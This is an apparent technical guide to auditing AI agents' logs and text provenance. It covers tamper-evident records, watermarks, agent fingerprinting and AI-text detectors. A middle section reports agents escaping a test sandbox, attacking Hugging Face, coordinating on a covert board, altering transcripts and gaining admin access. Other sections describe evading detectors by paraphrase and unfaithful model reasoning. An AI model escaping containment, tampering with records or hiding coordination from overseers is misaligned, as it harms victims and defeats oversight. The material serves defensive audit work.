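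### Signatures, transparency logs and attestation

A *digital signature* is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly this text. This prevents outsiders from forging records, but an operator that holds the private key can sign a rewritten record as easily as the original. A draft log format called Agent Audit Trail, also on the IETF's website, combines a hash chain with optional signatures. Even with both, the auditor would need a witness to catch an operator that rewrites the log.

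A *transparency log* is an append-only log that issues a receipt for every signed record it accepts. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) explains that once the log has issued a receipt, nobody can deny that the record existed or what it contained at the time. The log must also present the same history to every auditor. Otherwise, an operator could show one version to a regulator and another to a customer. For anyone worried that the log itself could be compromised, the paper recommends registering records with several logs and comparing them.

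*Attestation* provides evidence about the environment that produced a record, including what software was running and how it was configured. In hardware attestation, a chip typically hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the software can't extract. A verifier compares the hash with a list of approved values. If it matches one, the auditor has good evidence that the record came from the approved recorder rather than a program imitating it.

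Kühlewind and Birkholz use "attestation" for a range of assurances, the weakest of which is an agent signing a statement about its own actions. If a vendor describes its logs as "attested", the auditor should ask who signed what.

| Technique | What an auditor can detect | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain kept by the operator | Edits and deletions without resealing | The operator |
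| Witness | Changes to records that were in the log at its last visit | The witness's independence, and that every event reached the log |
| Merkle tree | Whether a particular record is under a stored root | Whoever stores the root |
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | The holder of the key |
| Transparency log | Changes after registration, or different histories for different readers | The log's operator, and that every record was registered |
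| Hardware attestation | Records from unapproved software | The chip maker, the list of approved values and the recorder's code |

None of these techniques can show that an entry is true. If a tool returns a false result, an approved recorder will still store it. To find such errors, the auditor needs a second record of the same event from a different source.

### Halo-record

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes Brian Kuan's small Python package of the same name, which runs inside an agent and logs its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Each action becomes one line in a hash-chained file. A developer can add the package to an agent with one line of code, and adapters import records from OpenTelemetry, MCP servers and gateways. Anyone can check the chain without a key or an account. To help reveal missing records, the package has a command that sends the record count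 and head hash to a witness.

The package stores a hash and a redacted summary of the arguments instead of the raw text, using pattern matching to remove common kinds of secrets and personal data. This suits a vendor that wants to show a customer what its agent did, but a provenance auditor usually needs the raw text as well. Pattern matching can also miss a secret in an unusual format, which is then hard to remove from an append-only file.

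The recorder runs inside the agent, so it records events only when the agent's software calls it. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, so an auditor should also ask who pays the witness and whether the operator can influence it. He told Help Net Security that the project is at an early stage and that most adopters are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### The IETF draft on auditing agents

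*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) assumes that nobody should trust the agent's account of itself. Kühlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, published the first version in May and a second in September. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and it expires in March 2027. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* page includes a request for a meeting to discuss a charter for work on the subject.

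In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which contacted an airline's agent, and the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong before asking for a refund.

In the proposed design, each participant keeps its own records. The draft defines four types:

- Interaction records cover prompts, responses and approvals.
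- Action records cover calls to tools and services.
- Delegation records cover authority that one party gives another.
- Authorization transition records cover changes in what an agent may do.

Each request carries a shared identifier, so an auditor can connect records from different companies. The service receiving a call records what it received, and the auditor can compare that with the agent's version. An independent auditing service signs the records and registers them with a transparency log.

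This gives an auditor a much better chance of catching false or missing entries than a single log does, but it depends on the other parties keeping records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design doesn't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. They also allow each agent's operator to run its own audit store and exchange records with the other side, which requires more trust in the operators.

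Privacy is a problem even if the transparency log receives only hashes, because registration reveals that an interaction took place and when. None of the four record types links a passage to the text it came from.

### Completeness checks without cryptography

An auditor with only an ordinary log and no witness can still look for missing entries. The quickest check is for gaps in sequence numbers. If the harness numbers each event as it happens, a jump from 212 to 215 means two records are missing. This check won't reveal missing records if an operator has renumbered the log or if the records are missing from the end.

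The model provider's bill is harder for the operator to change. Take the 40-call run used earlier to compare storage methods, in which the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call. The log shows 40 calls and 1,960,000 input tokens, but the bill shows 43 calls and 2,236,000 tokens. If the run had continued, its next three calls would have used:

90,000 + 92,000 + 94,000 = 276,000 tokens

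This is exactly the difference, so the log probably stops three calls too early. Real discrepancies are rarely this easy to explain, because the harness may have repeated calls after a timeout, or several agents may share one account. Giving each agent its own key makes the comparison much easier.

Logs kept by the tools an agent uses, such as a wiki's access log or a mail server's record of sent messages, also help check whether the agent's trace is accurate. If the wiki logged a visit by the agent that isn't in the trace, the trace is missing a record. If the trace shows a successful visit that the wiki didn't log, either the trace is wrong or the agent read a saved copy of the page.

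Network records can reveal activity that the harness did not record, such as a script contacting a website directly. They usually contain addresses, times and data volumes but not the content, and they won't show a tool that runs entirely on the local machine.

Events can be missing from both logs, and the auditor can estimate how many with *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a trace has 900 tool calls and the tools' own logs have 950, with 870 in both. The estimated total is:

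900 × 950 / 870 ≈ 983

The two logs together contain 980 different calls, so about three are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the logs lose records independently. If one network failure stopped both logs, the true number of missing calls could be much higher.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the models' actions as unintended. The investigations that followed tested, on a large scale, how well people can use incomplete records to reconstruct what agents did.

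Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, refers to the "full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. But the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July that the company was "able to recover". Kuan told Help Net Security that, according to Hugging Face's write-up, only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved. The 17,600 is therefore best read as a minimum, and any percentage based on it describes only the recovered actions.

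Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from the agent's logs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. It matched them to shell commands and compared them with its own platform logs. This comparison is valuable because the attacker and the victim kept separate records. Hugging Face also deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted content.

The logs were too long to read by hand quickly. Help Net Security calculates that someone reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break. Hugging Face used AI to read them instead. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found that most of the actions had failed, so the number of actions is a poor measure of the damage.

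The pace also affects how often a witness would need to visit. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recovered actions for 11 July, the busiest day. At that rate, hourly visits would leave up to 320 actions unprotected between visits, and visits every minute would leave about five.

Neither company could identify the incident from its own records alone. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was behind it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. A shared identifier like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose might have helped them make the connection sooner,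 if the agents' unauthorised traffic had carried it.

### Tracing 70,000 messages to their writers and readers

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

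They reconstructed who had written and read what by combining two sources:

1. From 1.2 million entries on the message board, they reassembled about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, many of which the agents had split into hundreds of pieces. A few thousand more remained unclassified.
2. OpenAI searched its transcripts for the board's address and supplied 1,196 of them. With an earlier, overlapping set, this made about 1,300.
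3. They traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.
4. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators estimated the time of each action and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

The earlier set contained about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen this way can help explain how an attack developed, but it can't show what share of agents took part. The later search found agents that had used the board, whether or not they joined the attack.

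This tracing showed that in 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received work from the same coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 50%. The investigators had at first mistaken part of the coordinating agent's name for a project phase, which is easy to do when agents choose their own names.

To test completeness, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. From this, they concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity because most had small gaps, some of them caused by resets of the agents' environments that erased recent history.

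The agents also used other channels, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of their messages on the system they had misused to communicate. If both estimates are right, the investigators could trace roughly 86% of the messages on that system to an action in a transcript (0.95 × 0.90). Agents also exchanged some files elsewhere.

### What the investigators could not establish

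OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletions and thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but they couldn't rule it out. If the system had kept its messages in a hash chain, and a witness had stored the message count and head hash every hour, they could have checked every message up to the last hash stored before the agents gained that access.

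They also found that agents had altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and couldn't rule out other alterations that were harder to spot. They don't know why many agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July. They also couldn't rule out that a small part of the activity came from models other than the two they identified.

The investigators could request transcripts from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction, but an independent copy would have been stronger evidence.

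GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The same model had also run about 5% of the agents under investigation. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked its work where they could, but it had produced well over a thousand pages. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. An auditor in the same position should have a different model, or a person, review a random sample of the transcripts.

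The investigators lacked access to a model as well as to some records. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. That strongly suggests that the board influenced them, but to test whether a particular message changed what an agent did, the investigators would have had to replay the step without that message. They couldn't do so for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that ran them. An operator that withdraws a model after an incident should therefore keep a secure copy that investigators can run.

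## Finding out whether the system wrote its own context

With a reasonably complete record, an auditor can search for the author of a piece of text in the context. The best place to look is the *output log*, which stores everything the agent has written, including responses, files, memory entries and messages to other agents. If the operator kept no such log, or the same model may have written the text elsewhere, the auditor has to rely on labels, watermarks or style.

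The table runs from the strongest test to the weakest, judged by how specifically a positive result points to the system under audit.

| Test | What a positive result suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output log, by identifier or exact hash | This deployment produced exactly this text | Edited text, and output that nobody logged |
| Near-duplicate matching | The text resembles something this deployment produced | Short passages and heavy rewriting |
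| Author metadata and signed credentials | An account or key holder claimed the text | Copied text, and agents working under a person's account |
| Watermark | A model using a particular key generated the text | Short, edited or predictable text |
| Stylistic fingerprint | The text has the habits of a known product | New products and changed habits |
| General AI-text detector | The wording is typical of AI | Reworded text, and which AI wrote it |

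### Searching the output log

If the harness gave the design note an identifier when the agent wrote it, and recorded that identifier when the agent read the note a month later, the auditor only has to join the two records. Without identifiers, the auditor can hash the segment and look for the same hash in the output log. A wiki page may contain one copied paragraph among ten new ones, so it helps to hash each paragraph as well as the whole page.

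Text can pick up invisible changes as people copy it between programs, and changing a single character changes its hash. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested a cleaning program on altered documents. It restored, byte for byte, 97% of those with added zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. It restored only 31% of those with lookalike letters from other alphabets, because its table of lookalikes lacked one version of the capital I. An auditor should clean both copies in the same way before hashing them, then compare the originals if the hashes match.

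A match in the output log alone doesn't prove that the agent wrote the text, because the agent may have copied it, for example by quoting a colleague's file in a reply. *SEFD* (2024), a method for detecting AI text, relies on the rule that a paraphrase can only appear after its original. Auditors can apply the same rule by checking that the agent's version is the oldest one known and that the text wasn't already in the agent's context when the agent wrote it.

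If the text has been edited, an auditor needs *near-duplicate matching*, which scores how closely a segment resembles each log entry and reports a match above a threshold. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed this as a service for model providers in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They had a paraphrasing model reword 300-token AI answers, and set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human answers. BM25, a standard search algorithm, matched 97.8% of the most heavily reworded GPT-2 XL answers to a log of 3,000 outputs, while watermark detection caught 55.8%. The models tested are long out of date, but BM25 works by comparing words and doesn't depend on any particular model.

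Paraphrases are harder to find in larger logs. As the log grew from 1 million to 15 million outputs, the share found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text based on books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text based on Wikipedia. The length of the text matters more than the size of the log. With only 20 tokens of text, BM25 found fewer than 25% of the paraphrases, and its performance levelled off only at around 50 tokens.

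A small example shows why short passages are difficult. Krishna and colleagues scored BM25's best match by the words it shared with the candidate text:

score = 2 × shared words / (words in A + words in B)

Take these three sentences:

- Design note: "The switch to the new library should take three weeks." (10 words)
- Wiki page: "Switching to the new library takes about three weeks." (9 words)
- A stranger's forum post: "Our move to the new library took three weeks." (9 words)

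Only the wiki sentence derives from the note, but the wiki and forum sentences each share six words with it, so both score 12/19, or 0.63.

A failed search can also be ambiguous. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that repeated paraphrasing may have destroyed the original meaning, or the matcher may have missed a faithful paraphrase. It is also possible that the operator never logged the original.

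An operator can search its own deployment's log, but only the model's provider could search the output generated for every customer. Krishna and colleagues warn that offering this search as a service could put customers' privacy at risk, even if it answers only yes or no. Open models have no central log because people can run them on their own machines.

### Account names and signed labels

Metadata can identify an author even if the output log is gone, but its reliability varies between agents. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) explains how AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests, identifies five coding agents. GitHub Copilot and Devin use dedicated bot accounts. Cursor's agent appears as the committer in 92.5% of its pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex is identifiable through its platform integration. Claude Code commits under the developer's own account, so AIDev can recognise its work only by a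 trailer in the commit message, which a developer can remove.

A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote something. AIDev classed 6,618 pull requests as human based on the accounts that submitted them. Ghaleb found that 334 of these (5.0%) contained explicit signs of an AI agent, such as a link to its session. The true share is probably higher, because this count excludes pull requests where an agent left no such sign.

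A *content credential* is a digitally signed statement, attached to a file, about who or what made the file. A valid signature is good evidence that the holder of the signing key made the statement. But if someone pastes a paragraph from a signed PDF into a wiki, the credential isn't copied with the text. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) explains that the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice on marking AI output takes this into account. The Code generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark, but accepts a single layer of marking for free-form text.

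### Watermarks

A text *watermark* is a statistical pattern that the provider introduces while the model is choosing its words. Google's SynthID-Text, which runs in Gemini, uses a tournament. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible next token.
2. The software draws two candidates according to the model's own probabilities.
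3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and chance settles a tie.

Anyone with the key can later recalculate the scores. About half the tokens in unmarked text should score 1, and more than half in marked text. Let C be the probability that both candidates are the same token. Identical candidates score 1 half the time, while at least one of two different candidates scores 1 three-quarters of the time:

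P(score = 1) = C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

If two tokens are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the probability is 62.5%. If only one token is possible, C is 1 and the probability is 50%, the same as for unmarked text. Predictable text carries little or no mark. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) calls such text, including code and factual answers, "fundamentally unwatermarkable". If so, watermarking would not work on the 5,000 tokens of code in the database case.

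Editing weakens the mark because each score depends on five tokens. If someone replaces a random share δ of the tokens, Delbianco and colleagues calculate that (1 − δ)⁵ of the bias survives. Replacing 20% of the tokens therefore leaves 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the bias. The amount of text needed for equally strong evidence grows with the inverse square of the surviving bias, so the auditor would need about nine times as much. The Code of Practice asks signatories to watermark texts longer than 200 tokens, but in a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, texts of about that length could be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing.

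Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required AI-generated text to be marked since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. Signatories to the Code may restrict their text detectors to verified experts. The Commission has issued guidelines on how the duty applies to source code and to output meant only for other machines. An auditor should check those guidelines before drawing conclusions from the lack of a mark in an agent's code or its messages to other agents.

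Newer watermarks address some of these weaknesses. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta whose detector locates marked passages within a longer document and gives more weight to less predictable tokens. In the paper's own tests, the detector still found marked passages diluted tenfold with unmarked text, when methods that score the whole document failed. This would help with a wiki page that contains one pasted paragraph. In layered designs such as SynthID-Text, which runs several tournaments in a row, each successive layer adds less detectable signal. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that this decline is unavoidable and reports better detection when each layer is weaker.

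A positive watermark test usually identifies a provider's key, not the customer who ran the model. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes watermarks that carry a string of bits, which a provider could use to identify a deployment. Even then, people can forge a watermark in human text, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that watermarks built to survive editing are easier to forge. Sander and colleagues also found that a model trained on watermarked output can inherit a detectable trace of the watermark, so the text may come from a different model.

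### Fingerprints of coding agents

A stylistic *fingerprint* is a set of habits that distinguishes one product's output from another's. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026), published in January, was the first study of fingerprints for coding agents, and used 33,580 pull requests from five agents in AIDev. Ghaleb started with 53 features of the commit messages, descriptions, code changes and submission times, and removed 12 that largely duplicated others. He trained a classifier built from decision trees to identify the agent from the remaining 41, and tested it only on pull requests left out of its training.

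The classifier's average F1 was 97.2%, weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, and Codex accounts for 65% of them. If every agent counts equally, the average is 89%. The classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed most of the rest to Devin.

*AgenTag*, Ghaleb's follow-up from August, examines how much of such accuracy comes from agents labelling themselves. He first removed trailers such as "Generated with Claude Code", then links and template text that identify the tool, and finally the agents' names in ordinary sentences. He ran a new classifier on the remaining text of the descriptions and commit messages, then restored the markers and tested it again.

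| Agent | Pull requests | F1, January study | F1, *AgenTag*, markers removed | F1, *AgenTag*, markers restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.94 | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.85 | 0.739 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.67 | 0.446 | 0.717 |
| Weighted average | 33,580 | 0.97 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

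Most of the accuracy remains without the markers, so the agents do have recognisable habits. Claude Code is the exception. AIDev identified all 458 of its pull requests by their trailers, so a classifier that uses the trailers is partly relying on the same evidence that determined the labels.

Markers had also distorted the features in the January study. A trailer takes up its own line, so it turns a one-line commit message into a multi-line one. For Devin, the share of multi-line messages was 84% with markers and 28% without, and for Copilot it was 55% and 2%. This share was the most important feature in the January classifier, and the study concluded that Codex writes extensive multi-line messages. *AgenTag* found instead that Codex writes very short messages, with a median of 35 characters, and that the feature singled out Codex because Codex scored low on it.

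Ghaleb trained the *AgenTag* classifier on four agents at a time and measured how well it recognised the fifth as unfamiliar. Given one pull request from a known agent and one from the unseen agent, it ranked the unseen agent's as less familiar about 84% of the time. He recommends using such results to choose which pull requests to review, not to decide who wrote them. In a separate test on balanced samples, the classifier distinguished AI-written pull requests from human ones with an F1 of 0.89, but 334 of the examples labelled "human" had AI markers, so some of the labels were probably wrong.

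Fingerprints also go out of date. When Ghaleb trained on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested on the rest, the unweighted average F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.749, and the F1 for Devin fell to 0.71.

In the database case, the main difficulty is that the signal is in how agents describe their changes. On a balanced sample, descriptions and commit messages together gave an F1 of 0.890, and code alone gave 0.589. The auditor would need the original pull requests, because the code in the agent's context is unlikely to be enough. A fingerprint also identifies only the product, so it can't distinguish the team's own agent from another company's installation of the same product.

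### General detectors after rewriting

General detectors look for wording that is typical of AI. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested how well they cope with rewriting, starting from 1,800 human texts and matching AI versions by four small open models. They set each detector to flag 1% of the human originals wrongly. The two best detectors flagged the following shares:

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
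|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| An AI wrote it and the same model reworded it | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| A person wrote it and an AI reworded it | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Shill and Nandi also tested human text that an AI had paraphrased. Binoculars flagged 14% of it, and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 7% to 20%. Shill and Nandi count these flags as false accusations, while Perrone and Romano count theirs as successes. Both views are defensible, since a person supplied the content and a model supplied the wording. An auditor who uses a detector has to decide whether the source of the content or the source of the wording matters.

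Simple edits can reduce detection more than paraphrasing does. In Shill and Nandi's tests, Binoculars caught 74% of unaltered AI text, 68% after a paraphrase, and 30% after synonyms replaced about a fifth of the words. A strong score on unaltered text is weak evidence that a detector will work on paraphrased text. Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, found that the most accurate combinations of detectors also lost the most under paraphrase.

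Detectors can also misclassify short texts. RADAR, another detector, flagged 61% of human passages cut to 50 words as machine-written, and many memory entries are no longer than that. Shill and Nandi used English texts collected in 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

### What a flag is worth

As with NeuroTaint's alarms, many of a detector's flags are false when the text it looks for is uncommon. Take 1,000 segments, 10% of which the agent wrote, and a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

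Correct flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False flags: 900 × 0.05 = 45

False share of all flags: 45 / (90 + 45) = 1/3

One flag in three is false. If the agent wrote only 2% of the segments, 73% of the flags would be false.

The auditor can still estimate the total. The detector flagged 135 segments, or 13.5%, and correcting for its known error rates recovers the true share:

(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

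The correction depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the auditor knows only that this rate is between 3% and 8%, the estimate ranges from 12% down to 7%. Auditors should ideally measure both error rates on text of known origin from the same deployment.

### Direct and ancestral share

Two measures describe how much of a context leads back to the system. The *direct share* is the fraction of context tokens that the system wrote. The *ancestral share* adds the tokens that anyone derived from the system's writing. In the database case, the design note counts towards both, and the wiki page only towards the ancestral share:

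Direct share: 3,000 / 12,000 = 25%

Ancestral share: (3,000 + 2,000) / 12,000 = 42%

A large gap between them means that much of the system's writing has come back under other people's names.

The ancestral share depends on whether you count passages or whole documents. If 500 tokens of the wiki page describe a test that the engineer ran herself, counting by passage lowers the share to 4,500 / 12,000, or 38%. Counting whole documents is quicker, but it overstates the share more each time someone adds new material to a document. An audit report should state which unit it uses.

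### Counting independent roots

Neither share shows how many independent sources support a claim. A *root* is a source that did not take the claim from another source in the record. To count a claim's roots, the auditor traces each supporting document back to the source where the claim first appears, then counts the distinct sources.

In the database case, the design note and the wiki page look like two supports and are one, because the page summarises the note. Tracing the note's own sources might give this result:

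| Claim | Documents in the context that support it | Root |
|---|---|---|
| The switch will take three weeks | Design note, wiki page | A page on the vendor's website |
| The code has many workarounds for the old library | Code, design note, wiki page | The code |
| The new library makes the workarounds unnecessary | Vendor's documentation, design note, wiki page | The vendor's documentation |

The three claims appear to have eight supports in total, but each claim has only one root. For two of the claims, that root is the vendor, who wants the team to switch. If the engineer had timed a trial migration and also got three weeks, her trial would be a second root for the estimate, even if she reported it on the page that summarises the note.

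### Cases that resist a simple label

When a person edits AI text, the auditor can compare the two versions. If a developer reworded 600 of the design note's 3,000 tokens, the direct share would fall to 2,400 / 12,000, or 20%. The ancestral share would still be 42%, because the new wording derives from the old.

Text that another company produced with the same model counts as self-produced only if the system boundary covers the model wherever it runs. If a watermarked text has no match in a complete output log, that suggests it came from another company's use of the model, although a forged or inherited watermark would look the same. Such a text may be a separate root, but the auditor should note the shared model beside the count.

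A person who repeats the system's advice is harder to spot. Suppose the engineer reads the design note and a month later tells the agent, "The old library has to go." The words are her own, so a watermark or style test would correctly come back negative. The link to the note might show up only in the wiki's access log or in her explanation. If she was repeating the note, her message belongs in the ancestral share. It may give the agent permission to act, but it adds no evidence that the switch is a good idea.

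The origin of some text will remain unknown. For watermark tests, Delbianco and colleagues use three verdicts: "watermark supported", "not supported" and "inconclusive". They compare a text's score with the scores of texts known to be marked and texts known to be unmarked. The verdict is "watermark supported" if the score would be unusual for an unmarked text but not for a marked one, and "not supported" if the reverse is true. If the score fits both groups or neither, the verdict is "inconclusive".

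The auditor chooses a separate error limit for each group of comparison texts. With n texts in a group, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit on false attribution requires at least 99 unmarked texts. The limits hold only if the comparison texts resemble the text under test. The same procedure works for other detectors, with known human and known agent text from the deployment as the two groups.

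### Reporting a range

The auditor finds the lower end of a range by counting all tokens of unknown authorship as someone else's, and the upper end by counting them as the system's. In the database case, suppose again that 1,000 tokens of the code have no known author. If the system is defined as the model wherever it runs, the authorship of the 2,000 tokens of vendor documentation is also unknown, because the vendor may have used the same model to write them.

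| System boundary | Direct share | Ancestral share |
|---|---|---|
| This deployment | 25% to 33% | 42% to 50% |
| The model, wherever it runs | 25% to 50% | 42% to 67% |

The auditor should name the record that would narrow these ranges. For example, the session transcripts behind the 1,000 tokens of code could reduce each of the deployment's ranges to a single figure. A detector flag on the vendor's documentation wouldn't narrow them, because it can't show which model wrote the text.

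## Testing which inputs changed the recommendation

An auditor who has established that the agent wrote the design note still doesn't know whether the note changed the recommendation. The auditor can investigate by asking the agent for its sources and reasons, comparing the recommendation's wording with each input, or replaying the step with an input removed or altered.

| Evidence | Which of the five claims it can support | How it can mislead |
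|---|---|---|
| The agent's citations and stated reasons | None alone, though they suggest what to test | The agent cites a source it didn't need, or omits one that mattered |
| Similarity between output and input | Claim 3 (content derives from the note), once the auditor has ruled out other sources | Another document contains the same content, or the note changed the decision without leaving any words in it |
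| Replay | Claim 4 (the note changed the output), claim 5 if a rule was in force, and claim 3 if an altered figure reappears in the output | Another input supplies the same information |

None of the three replaces the access records and saved requests behind claims 1 and 2. Asking a model to read the trace and identify the responsible step isn't a good substitute for replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy on one benchmark of this task is about 14%.

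### Citations and stated reasons

A citation can be correct without being *faithful*, which requires that the answer depended on the cited source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes *post-rationalised* citations, where the model already has the answer and then finds a document that agrees with it.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory when the answer is also in the documents. They took a value from the answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the documents, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the documents, while one that repeated the original value had relied on what it learned in training. Across six small open models, the share of classifiable answers that came from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%.

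The four largest models still cited a passage in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same share as in their answers from the documents. The researchers had removed the answers the models gave from memory from the documents, so the cited passages could not have contained them. Software that checks whether a passage supports a sentence did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

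The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For one model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the false date was off by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for a mechanism inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document. They suggest that this process can run alongside the one that produces the answer. They studied one small model, mostly on single-fact questions, so larger agents may work differently.

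An unfaithful or unsupported citation can also pass from one agent to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) gives an example in which a subagent cited a real document for figures that the document didn't support, and the main agent copied the figures and the citation into its report. The main agent had reported the subagent's note accurately, so an auditor had to check the subagent's sources to find the error.

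Stated reasoning has similar problems. Researchers often test it by planting a hint in a question and checking how often models that follow the hint mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in which this rate was as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that the rate varied by 50 percentage points between them, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another.

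Planted hints are simpler than a design note, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found unfaithful reasoning when no hints were planted. In some cases, the reasoning gave no false cause but left out something important to the decision. The auditor should save both the model's reasoning and its answer, since a hint can be mentioned in one and not the other. If neither mentions the design note, that is little evidence that the note had no effect.

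### How LMLineage matches sentences to sources

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, trace each sentence of an agent's output to the input it most resembles. Their software runs beside the agent, without access to the model's internals and without running the model again. It uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar words or sentences have similar numbers. For each output sentence, the software takes these steps:

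1. Compare every word in the sentence with every word in each input document.
2. In each document, find the stretch of text, or *window*, whose words match the sentence best.
3. Compare the sentence as a whole with each document's best window. This gives a similarity score, Sim, for each document.
4. Choose the document with the highest score as the source.
5. Copy the source labels from the winning window, and multiply the confidence c in each label by the similarity: c′ = c × Sim. Text in an original document starts with c = 1.
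6. Assign whatever remains, 1 − Σc′, to the model's own knowledge.

To score a window in step 2, the software finds the closest match in the window for each word of the sentence, averages these matches, and multiplies the average by the square root of the window's length. Making a window longer can't lower the average and always raises the multiplier, so under the published formula the whole document would score highest unless something limits the length. Hou and colleagues say windows are typically about as long as the output sentence, and they plan to test other scoring formulas.

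The last two steps can be misleading when text passes through several summaries. Suppose the three-week estimate goes from the vendor's page to a compaction summary, then to the design note and finally to the recommendation, with a similarity of 0.9 each time. The confidence that it came from the vendor falls to:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The software would attribute the other 27% to what the model learned in training, although the whole estimate came from the vendor. Label propagation has the opposite fault of overstating a source's influence, because its labels never weaken.

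### What the LMLineage tests measured

The main test used ten Chinese-language questions with web pages as sources. With help from a language model, Hou and colleagues labelled each of the 71 sentences in one model's answers as coming mainly from the user's prompt, the web or the model itself. They then had three other models answer the same questions and compared two methods of finding the source, the best-window method and line matching. Line matching compares each output sentence with every input sentence.

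| Model that wrote the answers | Sentences | Accuracy, best window | Accuracy, line matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 0.794 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65 | 0.723 | 0.508 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

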